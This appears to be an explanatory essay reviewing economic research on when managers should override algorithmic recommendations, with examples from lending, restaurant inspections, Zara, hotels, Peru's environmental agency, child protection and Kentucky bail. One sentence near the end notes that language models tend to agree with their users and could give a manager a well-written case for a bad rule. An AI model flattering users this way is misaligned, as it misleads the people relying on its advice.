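Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when they have a better system. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a job that required mathematical ability. The CVs came from an international skills survey that had also tested each person's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect algorithm, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Those with the weaker algorithm spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to follow its advice automatically than those with better ones. Dell'Acqua also reports that they judged the applicants more accurately.

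The finding on effort supports Athey and colleagues' mechanism, but the finding on accuracy is a weak argument for buying a worse system. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the good one. The good algorithm alone was right about 85% of the time, so an employer that wanted accurate choices would have done best to follow it without involving the recruiters. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in several words as well as in the accuracy figure, so it's unclear from the experiment which difference led recruiters to put in less effort.

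The recruiters with the good algorithm lost about ten points by rejecting advice that was mostly right. Athey and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of mistake, because the officer in it may choose selfishly but never mistakes a good option for a bad one once she has learned what the options are worth.

### What discretion is worth

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A manager who can override the system corrects 80 of the wrong ones but also reverses 150 of the 900 sound ones. Although she catches most of the system's mistakes, the number of errors rises from 100 to 170, because she misses 20 and introduces 150.

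If all errors cost the same, the organisation should take away her discretion. If they don't, it needs to compare what she saves with what she spoils. Discretion helps when

80 × (cost of an uncorrected error) > 150 × (cost of a wrongful reversal)

A wrongful reversal must therefore do less than 80/150, or about 53%, of the harm of an uncorrected error. Counting the manager's time would lower this limit.

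On the bank's earlier figures, a loan of 100 gains 15 if it is repaid and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. If all 1,000 recommendations are approvals for loans of this size, the manager saves 4,800 by stopping 80 bad loans. She also turns away 150 good borrowers, which costs 2,250, so the bank is 2,550 better off. If all 1,000 are refusals, she earns the bank 1,200 by reversing 80 mistaken ones, but she also lends to 150 people who will default, which costs 9,000. The bank is then 7,800 worse off.

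A manager with the same record on both kinds of case should therefore be allowed to veto approvals but not to overturn refusals. The Chinese lender's officers often overturned refusals. Doing so is profitable only if they are far better than this manager at finding creditworthy applicants among the rejected, or if a good client is worth much more than the interest on one loan.

Discretion also loses value as the system improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the manager's habits don't change, she corrects 40 and reverses about 158 sound ones. A wrongful reversal must now cost less than about 25% of an uncorrected error. A company that upgrades its model and leaves its override rules alone may turn a useful check into a source of losses. (How managers' overrides turn out in practice is a matter for field evidence.)

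The organisation can also change which recommendations the manager sees. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a company that weighs the harm of rejecting a good applicant separately from the harm of hiring a bad one. Its hiring manager has information that the algorithm lacks, and preferences that the company doesn't know. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend rejection, or make no recommendation. In an online experiment with 25 hypothetical hiring decisions per participant, the best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only where they were unsure. People who used it did better than unaided people and better than any of the algorithms alone. For the manager with 150 wrongful reversals, advice designed around her weaknesses might be better than removing her discretion.

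### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

In the approaches described so far, the organisation decides once who has the final say. But an AI system can get worse when the economy changes, or better when its developers retrain it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting the system's authority continuously, using Bayes' rule to revise beliefs as new evidence comes in.

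His method needs a *reference process*, which is an independently validated way of making the same decision without the AI's recommendation. What the organisation does is a weighted average:

action = w × (AI recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation)

If the AI system recommends lending the bakery 100,000, the reference process recommends 60,000 and the AI system's weight, w, is 0.25, the bank lends 70,000. Weighted averaging works for amounts and portfolios, but not for a choice between approving and refusing a loan.

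To set w, the organisation keeps a belief about which of several hidden states its environment is in, such as a calm or a stressed credit market. At each date it first works out what it would expect from its last belief, b, and from how often one state follows another:

π(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × P(i → j)

It then multiplies each expected probability by the AI system's current evidence for that state, q, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

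new b(j) = q(j)π(j) / Σₖ q(k)π(k)

Suppose that yesterday the bank thought there was an 80% chance the market was calm. Calm markets stay calm 90% of the time, and stressed ones turn calm 20% of the time, so before any news the bank expects a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% chance of calm today. The AI system then reads the day's reports and puts calm at 30% and stress at 70%. Combining the two estimates gives a new probability of calm of 0.3 × 0.76 / (0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.24), or about 58%.

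Dixon turns this belief into a measure called *Belief-at-Risk*:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the entropy of the belief, scaled from 0 to 1. D measures how far the belief has just moved, and C is the expected loss given the belief. In the example, H is 0.98 and D is 0.13. If stress would cost the bank 10 and calm would cost it nothing, C is 4.2 and BaR is about 4.7. If the belief had stayed at 80% calm, BaR would have been about 1.4.

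The decision rule is to choose the level of authority that maximises

expected return − λ₁ × operational risk − λ₂ × w × BaR − λ₃ × (distance from the reference)² − λ₄ × cost of intervening

plus the discounted value of being in a good position to decide later. The λs express the organisation's appetite for each kind of risk. A cautious bank raises λ₂, and the system then loses authority faster when beliefs become uncertain or unstable. A system that merely reports more confidence gains no authority, which is a useful safeguard against fluent but unfounded advice.

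The belief in this method, however, is about the market, not the AI system, so updating it with Bayes' rule does not directly show how far the system can be trusted. Dixon treats the system's reliability as a separate diagnostic, based on its validation record. This diagnostic is one of the inputs to the policy but has no term of its own in the decision rule.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets and on a replay of real market data, in which he deliberately degraded stored AI outputs. He did not test it in a working organisation. The average annual growth of the portfolio over 500 simulations per scenario was:

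| Simulated AI system | Reference process alone | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevents most of the damage from a bad system but gives up much of the gain from a good one. Dixon ranks it above five simpler rules overall, but half of that ranking comes from a score that penalises giving the AI authority when risk is high, which is close to what the policy is designed to avoid. On investment performance alone, it tied for first with a rule based on a confidence threshold.

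When Dixon raised the quality of the AI evidence in the replay from its lowest level to its highest, the policy raised the system's authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its volatility, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing how the policy behaves and does not claim to have found a profitable strategy. Still, a manager would want to see results improve as the system gains authority before she adopted the policy.

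*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulated switching control between a person and an AI, with a fee for each switch. Quadrupling the fee cut the average number of switches from 1.3 to 0.9 when the AI started in control and from 1.9 to 0.7 when a person did. When human control was more expensive, people held it for less of the time and there were more incidents. A company that makes it cumbersome to take a decision back from the system may therefore leave the system in charge for too long.

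### Unknown goals and invisible errors

All these models assume that the organisation knows what it wants and can tell when a decision was wrong. Both assumptions are questionable.

Athey and colleagues' system always picks the option the bank prefers, so somebody must first put the bank's aims into a form that software can use. They acknowledge that this is difficult. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that AI systems inherit goals from different sources, some of which contradict each other. A bank may want growth, few defaults and a good reputation in the bakery's town without having decided how much of one it would give up for another.

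The model can include this doubt. Suppose the target of the 95% system from the earlier table leaves something out, so that its choices are worth only 80% of the best to the bank. The bank's payoff with the system in charge falls from 0.952 to about 0.76. With the officer in charge, it falls only from 0.910 to about 0.87, assuming she works as hard as before. A moderate mistake about goals therefore reverses the recommendation about who should be in charge, and the bank won't notice the mistake if it judges the system by the same faulty target.

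Economists usually answer that no contract can cover every contingency, so it matters who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. This favours leaving a person with the power to intervene even where the system normally decides. McLaughlin and Spiess answer part of the objection by allowing for a manager whose preferences are unknown, although they still assume that the company knows its own costs. For some questions, a company also needs less precise estimates than the formulas suggest. To use the 53% rule, it only has to judge whether a wrongful reversal costs more than about half as much as an uncorrected error.

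Errors are harder for a lender to measure. If the 150 wrongful reversals were refusals, the lender can't count them, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It could estimate the number by lending to a random sample of those applicants, but it would have to accept some defaults. Planted errors and old cases with known outcomes can test whether officers catch mistakes, but they can't reveal kinds of mistake that nobody has recognised yet. Dixon's reference process provides a fallback, but somebody must have validated it, which also requires a record of right and wrong decisions.

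These remedies all need many similar cases. A bank that makes thousands of small loans can estimate how often its system and its officers are wrong, and change who decides which loans. A board considering one merger on an AI system's advice has no such record. It can still ask who has studied the proposal, and whether that person would have studied it as closely if they didn't have the final say.

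## What happens when managers are free to override?

Letting a manager override a system helps only if the errors she corrects outweigh the ones she adds. Researchers have tried to measure this in a city inspections department, a fashion chain, a group of hotels, an environmental agency and a child-protection service. The systems ranked, priced, scheduled or scored, and none was a language model. The inspectors, shop managers and hoteliers seem to have disregarded a good deal of useful advice, while the environmental agency's managers and the social workers seem to have contributed something the software lacked.

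### Inspectors and their own lists

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated a pilot at the inspections department of a large American city. The department aimed to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year, but its 20 to 30 inspectors reached only about 40% of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered. The design and detailed figures are in an earlier draft of the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

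For about eight weeks in early 2016, the department used three rankings side by side:

- Each inspector ranked restaurants in the order in which she intended to visit them.
- A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations.
- A random forest, which is a model that combines many decision trees, used past violations together with data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings and opening hours.

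The department took the top restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them and asked inspectors to work down the combined list. It told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked those restaurants.

Inspectors give 1 point for a minor problem such as standing water, 2 for a critical one, and 5 for a risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those that either algorithm had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one additional serious violation. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, although the sample was so small that the true difference between them could be about 4 points in either direction.

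Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices. They visited 58% of the 293 restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of the 108 that only the random forest had ranked there and 29% of the 97 that only the simple average had.

Across those three groups, the inspectors found about 8 points per visit. By a rough calculation, visiting all the groups at the same rate would have raised this to nearly 9, and visiting the algorithms' choices first would have raised it to about 11. The inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the calculation assumes that the ones they skipped were just as dirty. Nobody knows whether that is true.

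The inspectors may have had good reasons that violation scores don't capture. When city staff asked them afterwards, they most often said that the recommendations ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had often driven past a closer restaurant on the algorithms' lists to reach their next inspection. They also did not do significantly better at catching up on overdue inspections, finding the most serious violations or covering the most popular restaurants. The published study is slightly more favourable to the inspectors than the draft. It concludes that they overrode the advice partly to serve other goals, but did not improve on those goals overall.

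The inspectors may have been following rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood. The restaurants the inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 or 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices. The differences for chains and seafood were small, so this explanation is tentative. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation, because the inspectors didn't know that an algorithm was involved.

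The pilot has other weaknesses. The department changed how it compiled the lists halfway through, after seeing that inspectors couldn't finish them. Past violation scores also depend partly on how strict the previous inspector was, so a ranking based on them may send inspectors back to restaurants that were no worse than others.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspections departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. The managers in the draft's smaller set of interviews had sensible reasons for this. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention just before the season starts, which software might not take into account. The pilot suggests either that such knowledge is rarer than managers believe or that inspectors mix it with many weaker hunches.

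### An old pricing rule at Zara

At the fashion chain Zara, the habit that competed with the system was an explicit rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied its end-of-season sales, in which one manager per country decides each week how far to cut prices. Before 2008, managers worked from a report that predicted when each group of products would sell out:

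run-out time = remaining stock ÷ current weekly sales

The usual practice was to cut the price if, at the current rate of sales, the stock would last beyond the end of the sale. Suppose a country's shops have 600 coats left, sell 100 a week at €40, and have four weeks to go. The coats would last six weeks, so the rule calls for a cut. At €40, the shops would sell 400 coats and take in €16,000. Cutting the price to €25 might clear the stock, but it would bring in at most €15,000.

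Managers also liked to merge price groups. Under Zara's rules, products that reach the same sale price must keep the same price as each other for the rest of the sale, so each merger leaves fewer prices to set. But merging too early stops managers from charging different prices for products that sell at different speeds.

Zara then introduced a system that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The company left the final decision to its country managers and expected them to follow the recommendations because their bonuses rose with revenue.

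Managers often overrode Zara's pricing system during the winter sale of 2010. Managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of its recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. Typically, the system recommended leaving a price unchanged and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut that managers made was almost 20%.

The pattern of overrides matches the old rule. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for every extra week a product group would take to sell out. When they did, they tended to end up with one fewer price group than the system advised.

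The number of decisions had a less uniform effect. Each additional price group made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 points more likely to override and, on weaker evidence, made franchise managers about 1.5 points less likely to. Some people under pressure seem to return to familiar methods, while others accept the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the own-shop managers, who all worked at headquarters in Spain, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their peers.

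Zara responded by changing the screen in two stages. In summer 2011, it began showing managers the measure the system was trying to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of what the opening stock would have fetched at full price. Stock worth €1 million that brings in €450,000 scores 45. This change had no significant effect, possibly because managers could not tell whether a given score was good. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score for the same week of the previous year. With both changes in place, adherence at the franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the own-shop countries, from a baseline of 46.4%.

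Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The managers of Zara's own shops who served as the comparison had helped to improve the screen, and might have changed their behaviour for that reason. The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of this movement is probably chance, because people with an unusually low or high figure in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next. But that can't explain why average adherence rose.

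A bigger limitation is that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recorded how often managers departed from the advice, but not how each departure affected revenue. The evidence that the overrides were costly comes mainly from the 2008 pilot. Revenue scores did improve between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but much else may have changed at Zara in those three years.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested how merchants' power to override recommendations affected profit at a car spare parts retailer. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca count it among the studies in which departing from recommendations was associated with worse outcomes. They also cite studies in which departures added useful information, and others in which only small departures or only large ones helped.

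### The cost of changing a hotel price

Managers at Zara had to set prices every week, whereas a manager in a small hotel can also do nothing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) shows how much this option matters, using almost 6 million daily room prices and recommendations from nine hotels over about 14 months. The hotels were mostly family-run resorts with around 50 rooms, and they paid an outside company for an algorithm that recommends prices.

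The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but the managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. The chance of a new price on any given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

When the managers did act, they copied the recommended price exactly about 84% of the time. This rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, although one might expect managers to check the biggest changes most carefully. Garcia and colleagues explain this by the effort involved. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, whereas setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in. On a busy day, only a large change gets a manager's attention, and the manager accepts it because that is quicker.

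Their model divides the decision into steps:

1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and knows how much time she can spare.
2. She may ignore the matter, in which case the old price stays.
3. If she gives it some attention, something relevant may come to mind, such as the chef being away.
4. She then either accepts the recommendation or makes the further effort of working out her own price.

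A manager who charges p when the best price is p* loses η(p − p*)² in profit, where η measures how much a mistake costs. Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the algorithm's data point to €110. If the manager does nothing, she loses 100η. The algorithm's designer would like her to change prices more often than she does, because software can change them at no cost. If the algorithm recommends €112 instead, she is more likely to notice, and copying a price that is €2 too high loses only 4η. Exaggerating can therefore raise profit even though it makes the recommendation less accurate.

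A manager who suspects that recommendations exaggerate price changes will follow them only partly. When managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommended price was associated with a change of only about 0.72% in the price they set. From this and other patterns, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2 on average, ranging from 1.05 to 1.5 across hotels.

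The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they had to infer the exaggeration. Their model assumes that managers correctly guess how biased the advice is. Managers who simply gave unbiased advice less than full weight would also pass on only part of each change.

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to simulate other arrangements. The managers' actual behaviour reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain came from changing prices more often, 10% from removing the exaggeration, and 10% from processing information without effort.

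No hotel in the study handed its pricing over to the algorithm, and the data came from the company that sells the recommendations. But even if the simulation is roughly right, managers need not lose their power to override. Most of the loss came from inaction, which a hotel could avoid by letting recommendations take effect unless the manager objects. Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies already let the algorithm change prices within an agreed range and require approval only for changes outside it.

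The online retailer Zalando has a similar arrangement. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of its products, while managers monitor them and can step in. When a manager does nothing, Zalando uses the algorithm's price, while the hotels keep last month's.

Managers can also leave a new freedom unused at first. In a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, reported in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, local managers given the right to set prices didn't use it for two months. After that, they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A company that evaluated the policy after six weeks would have concluded that it made no difference.

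### Managers who knew their staff

The strongest evidence for keeping managers in charge comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its analysts prepare cases against firms accused of breaking environmental law, and a case expires if the procedure isn't finished within nine months of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders used to assign cases to analysts. In 2023, facing a large backlog, the agency developed an algorithm to do it.

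The algorithm treated the task as a *knapsack problem*, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable items. The bag was an analyst's working time and the items were cases, each with an expected duration in days based on its complexity. The algorithm also evened out workloads and suggested a completion date for each stage of a case.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the two functions separately. They randomly divided 95 analysts into two groups, and the algorithm drew up case lists for all of them. The agency then deleted the lists of 39 analysts and asked managers to share out those 572 cases as they saw fit. The other 56 analysts received the 833 cases the algorithm had assigned them. Both groups' cases therefore came from the same pool. The researchers also randomised which cases displayed the suggested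 dates.

By the end of 2023, the analysts had completed about 40% of the cases, 44% in the managers' group and 38% in the algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that assignment by the algorithm lowered timely completion by 5 percentage points, or about 42 cases. Displaying a suggested date raised completion by about 4 points. They found no effect on fines or on how often firms appealed, so the managers' group does not seem to have gained speed by doing worse work.

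These estimates are fairly uncertain. Each is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval for the assignment effect runs from a loss of about 10 points to roughly zero. Their direction is more believable because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and found a plausible mechanism.

That mechanism is matching. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were about 15 points more likely than others to get a given complex case. In the algorithm's group, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm's assignment barely affected simple cases, and the loss occurred mostly in complex ones. Managers apparently knew who could cope with a hard file. (The evidence for this last step is thinner, since the difference between simple and complex cases is also significant only at the 10% level, and a separate test found no significant difference.)

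Two features of the experiment favoured the managers. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm assigned cases to them without any information about them. The managers made their choices later and could learn something about the new analysts first. They also had fewer than half the analysts to consider, which left them more time for each. If they had supervised everyone, they might have matched people to cases less well.

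The result does not contradict the restaurant study, because the two measured different things. In Peru, either managers assigned cases without seeing the algorithm's lists or the algorithm assigned them without the managers, so no one could override a recommendation. The experiment measured the value of the knowledge that an organisation loses when it takes managers out of a decision. Letting managers swap cases on the algorithm's list might have combined balanced workloads with sensible matching, but the agency did not try it.

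The suggested dates came closer to that kind of combination, because people were free to ignore them. Their estimated benefit was around 5 or 6 points for cases that managers had assigned and close to zero for cases that the algorithm had assigned. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the dates may have helped both groups a little. Some of the benefit may have come from analysts prioritising dated cases over the others on their lists.

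### A risk score for social workers

In Peru, managers and the algorithm worked separately. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested what happens when people see an algorithm's output and have full freedom to decide. The trial was in an American county's child-protection service, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse or neglect. They have a few minutes for each report and send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

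For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. A fairly simple statistical model calculated the score from child-welfare records that the workers could already read. The score was a prediction and not a recommendation, so there was no official answer to override. Teams looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

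In Grimon and Mills's study, which had a sample of 4,681, giving child-protection teams access to the score cut later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% compared with the control group, without raising the overall rate of investigation. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. The use of hospital records to measure harm is a strength, because a child-protection service's own figures depend partly on whom it decides to investigate.

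The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool turned their attention to information it didn't contain, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since the last report. It also spared them some of the work of searching through a family's history. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where the workers had written that they were unsure.

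A high risk score is not always a reason to act. A family may have a high score because the service has visited it many times, and one more visit may change little. Another family may have a moderate score but a new and worrying allegation. The model predicted how much danger a child was in, while the team could also consider whether an investigation would help. Grimon and Mills think the workers did consider this, although their data can't show it directly.

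The score also seems to have corrected some of the workers' errors. In the control group, teams investigated Black children far more often than others, even at the same level of risk. Teams with the score investigated low-risk Black children at about the same rate as other low-risk children, with no detectable rise in harm. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this finding needs confirmation. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, gender and income narrowed by about half, but the change was not statistically significant.

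Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm deciding alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. They instead estimated how it would have done, and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have outperformed it. Unlike the drop in injuries, that conclusion depends on their assumptions. The injury result is weaker in another way, because the benefit came from preventing the most severe 1% of harm and so probably depends on a fairly small number of children.

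### Why discretion helps in some places and not in others

These workplaces differ in so many ways that no comparison can isolate one cause. They do suggest what to look for.

| Setting | What people could know that the system lacked | What else influenced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant inspections | Local events, such as the start of a baseball season | Beliefs about older businesses, chains and seafood |
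| Zara | Sudden changes in local demand | The run-out rule |
| Hotels | News about the hotel itself | The effort of setting a price |
| Peru's agency | Each analyst's skill and reliability | A heavy backlog |
| Child protection | The new allegation and recent changes in the family | Concern for fairness and legal limits |

Private information is the usual justification for discretion, but people in all five settings had some. Its value depends on whether it is relevant to the particular decision and whether people act on it instead of on something else. In Peru, knowing the analysts was central to assigning cases. Hotel managers could have obtained very precise information, according to Garcia and colleagues, but rarely took the trouble. Individuals in the same job also differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that only about 10%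 of judges beat an algorithm when they overrode it, and that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information.

Old habits are most harmful when they look like expertise. A Zara manager who cut a price because stock was moving slowly was doing what had made her good at her job before 2008. One way to tell habit from knowledge is to check whether the overrides follow a simple rule. If the time until stock runs out predicts when a manager will override, the company could give the system that number and test whether it improves the prices. It is much harder to write a formula for a supervisor's decision to give a difficult file to a particular analyst because she has handled two like it before.

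**Conflicting goals** can make an override right even when it lowers the number that the system maximises. An inspector who skips a dirty restaurant to save an hour's drive may be using the day well. The restaurant study checked whether the inspectors had driven less and found little sign that they had. Other organisations could likewise check whether overrides bring the benefits that staff claim for them, such as protecting customers or saving time. Where they do, the system has the wrong target. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases in which researchers improved an algorithm after finding out why users departed from it.

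Workload affects whether people think about a recommendation at all, and a heavier one can lead to more overrides or fewer. Having more prices to set was associated with more overrides in Zara's own shops and fewer in its franchises. The hoteliers saved effort by leaving old prices in place or copying new ones. The child-protection tool was useful partly because it reduced the time spent searching records, leaving more for the judgement that only people could make. An extra recommendation that someone has to read, check and type in elsewhere uses up that time.

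People need feedback to find out that their overrides are bad. An inspector never learns what she would have found at the restaurants she skips, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a list based on her hunches will always seem to produce results. Zara's managers had seen stock figures for years before the system arrived, but they only began to see the revenue measure in 2011. Even then, it seems to have meant little to them until they could compare it with their own past performance.

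When a Zara manager changed a recommended price, the system showed her a new revenue forecast. A language model could also take her reason for the change into account. That might help a supervisor who knows that one analyst writes slowly and another has just returned from leave, since she could add those facts to the recommended assignment instead of discarding it. But language models tend to agree with their users, so one might equally give a manager who wants to clear her shelves, however low the price, a well-written argument for the old rule.

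## How does fear of blame affect what managers follow?

Habit, effort and private knowledge explain many overrides, but a manager also has her own career to think about. Suppose the loan officer lends the bakery 100 against the system's advice. If the bakery repays, the bank earns 15 and she probably gets nothing. If it defaults, the bank loses 60, which it can recover from the interest on four good loans. The officer can't spread the loss this way. The default counts against her at her next appraisal, and her superiors may ask why she ignored the system.

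She may therefore refuse a loan that she thinks the bank should make. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer call this a *defensive decision*, in which a manager picks an option she considers second best for the organisation because it protects her if something goes wrong. In *C.Y.A.* (2019), a survey of managers in a public administration, they found that such decisions were common. The survey was not about AI, and it relied on managers' own accounts, so managers may have left out the decisions they are least proud of.

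### Who takes the blame

An AI recommendation gives the manager someone or something to share the blame with, but only if she follows it. A typical pattern would be:

| | The decision turns out well | The decision turns out badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She follows the advice | She gets little credit, because the system favoured the same choice | She shares the blame with whoever built or chose the system |
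| She overrides it | She may get credit for her judgement | She takes the blame for the loss and for ignoring the advice |

The table assumes that people learn how a decision turned out, but a bank learns this only for the loans it approves. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges setting bail and health workers deciding whether to hospitalise someone are in the same position, because only their lenient mistakes become visible.

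This gives the officer a reason to follow a refusal she doubts, because nobody will find out if it was wrong. She may also follow an approval she doubts if her superiors want more loans and would excuse a default that the system didn't predict.

A manager who approves loans can gain by rejecting advice she believes. If her appraisal counts every default but ignores the good customers she turned away, refusing a loan is safer for her even when she agrees with the system's recommendation to approve it. Other managers may reject sound advice to show that the company still needs them, which might have influenced Zara's managers at headquarters.

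### How a recommendation changes the cost of an error

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this kind of fear into a model. In the bank's case, let c₁ be the cost of refusing a borrower who would have repaid and c₂ the cost of lending to one who defaults. An officer who shares the bank's interests approves a loan when she thinks the probability of default is no higher than

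c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

With costs of 15 and 60, that is 20%, the cut-off from the earlier example. McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra cost, Δ, which the officer bears only if she lends against a recommendation to refuse and the borrower defaults. Her cut-off for those cases falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If Δ is 75, the highest risk the officer will accept falls to 10%. An officer who puts the bakery's risk at 15% after weighing the system's advice would approve the loan by the bank's standard, but now refuses it.

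If a good loan adds only 5 to her appraisal but a default still subtracts 60, the same formula puts her personal cut-off at 5/65, or about 8%. She then refuses the bakery even if the system recommends approval and she agrees that the loan is worth making.

A loan officer may face extra audits or public criticism if a borrower defaults after she ignored a recommendation. She may also feel worse about that default than about one that happened after she followed the advice, even if her boss never hears about either. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure the loss.

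In the model, a higher Δ makes people follow recommendations more often and never improves the organisation's results, because it stops them from using what they know. The harm depends on how informative the recommendations are. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the officer and the system each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the borrower defaults if the two add up to 1 or more. The system recommends refusal when its number is above one half. With the bank's figures, mistakes cost an average of 6.0 per application if the officer decides without advice, 3.0 if she has advice and no fear, and 3.1 if Δ is 75. Even if she never overturned a refusal, the cost would be only about 3.4, so the advice is informative enough here that the bank should want it despite her fear.

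But suppose a weak system recommends refusing 100 applicants, and the officer correctly estimates the risk at 15% for 40 of them and far above 20% for the other 60. Lending to the 40 would earn the bank an expected 3.75 each, or 150 in total, but her personal cut-off is 10%, so she refuses all 100. If the system's advice contained nothing she didn't already know, the bank would have done better without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

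### Bail judges in Kentucky

It is hard to test whether recommendations affect people in this way, because organisations usually introduce predictions and recommendations together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case where the predictions came first. Judges in Kentucky set bail within a few minutes, over the phone, after a court employee describes the case. In early 2011, the employee could also tell the judge whether the defendant had a low, moderate or high risk of rearrest or of missing court. The risk level came from a 12-question checklist, worth up to 24 points, that officials had derived from a simple statistical model. A score of 13 or less meant low or moderate risk.

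In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

After the law took effect, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a baseline of 31%, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. Judges already had access to the risk levels before the law, which suggests that the recommendations did more than inform them.

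That estimate overstates the effect of the recommendation alone, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels. Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in about 80% of cases. She also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point threshold, before and after the law. From this comparison, and allowing for judges' earlier use of the risk levels, she concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases. (Albright's March 2024 draft gave 50%, and McKay reports the same figure.) Only about 16% of defendants at the threshold got lenient bail without a recommendation, so this is an increase of five or six percentage points.

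The most persuasive evidence concerns people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge would have learned almost nothing from hearing that such a defendant was "low risk", but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points in these cases.

Albright thinks the law gave judges reputational cover, because the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. She mentions judges in New York who told courts that they were releasing people only "because the law forced them to". She also cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime, which suggests that public criticism worries them.

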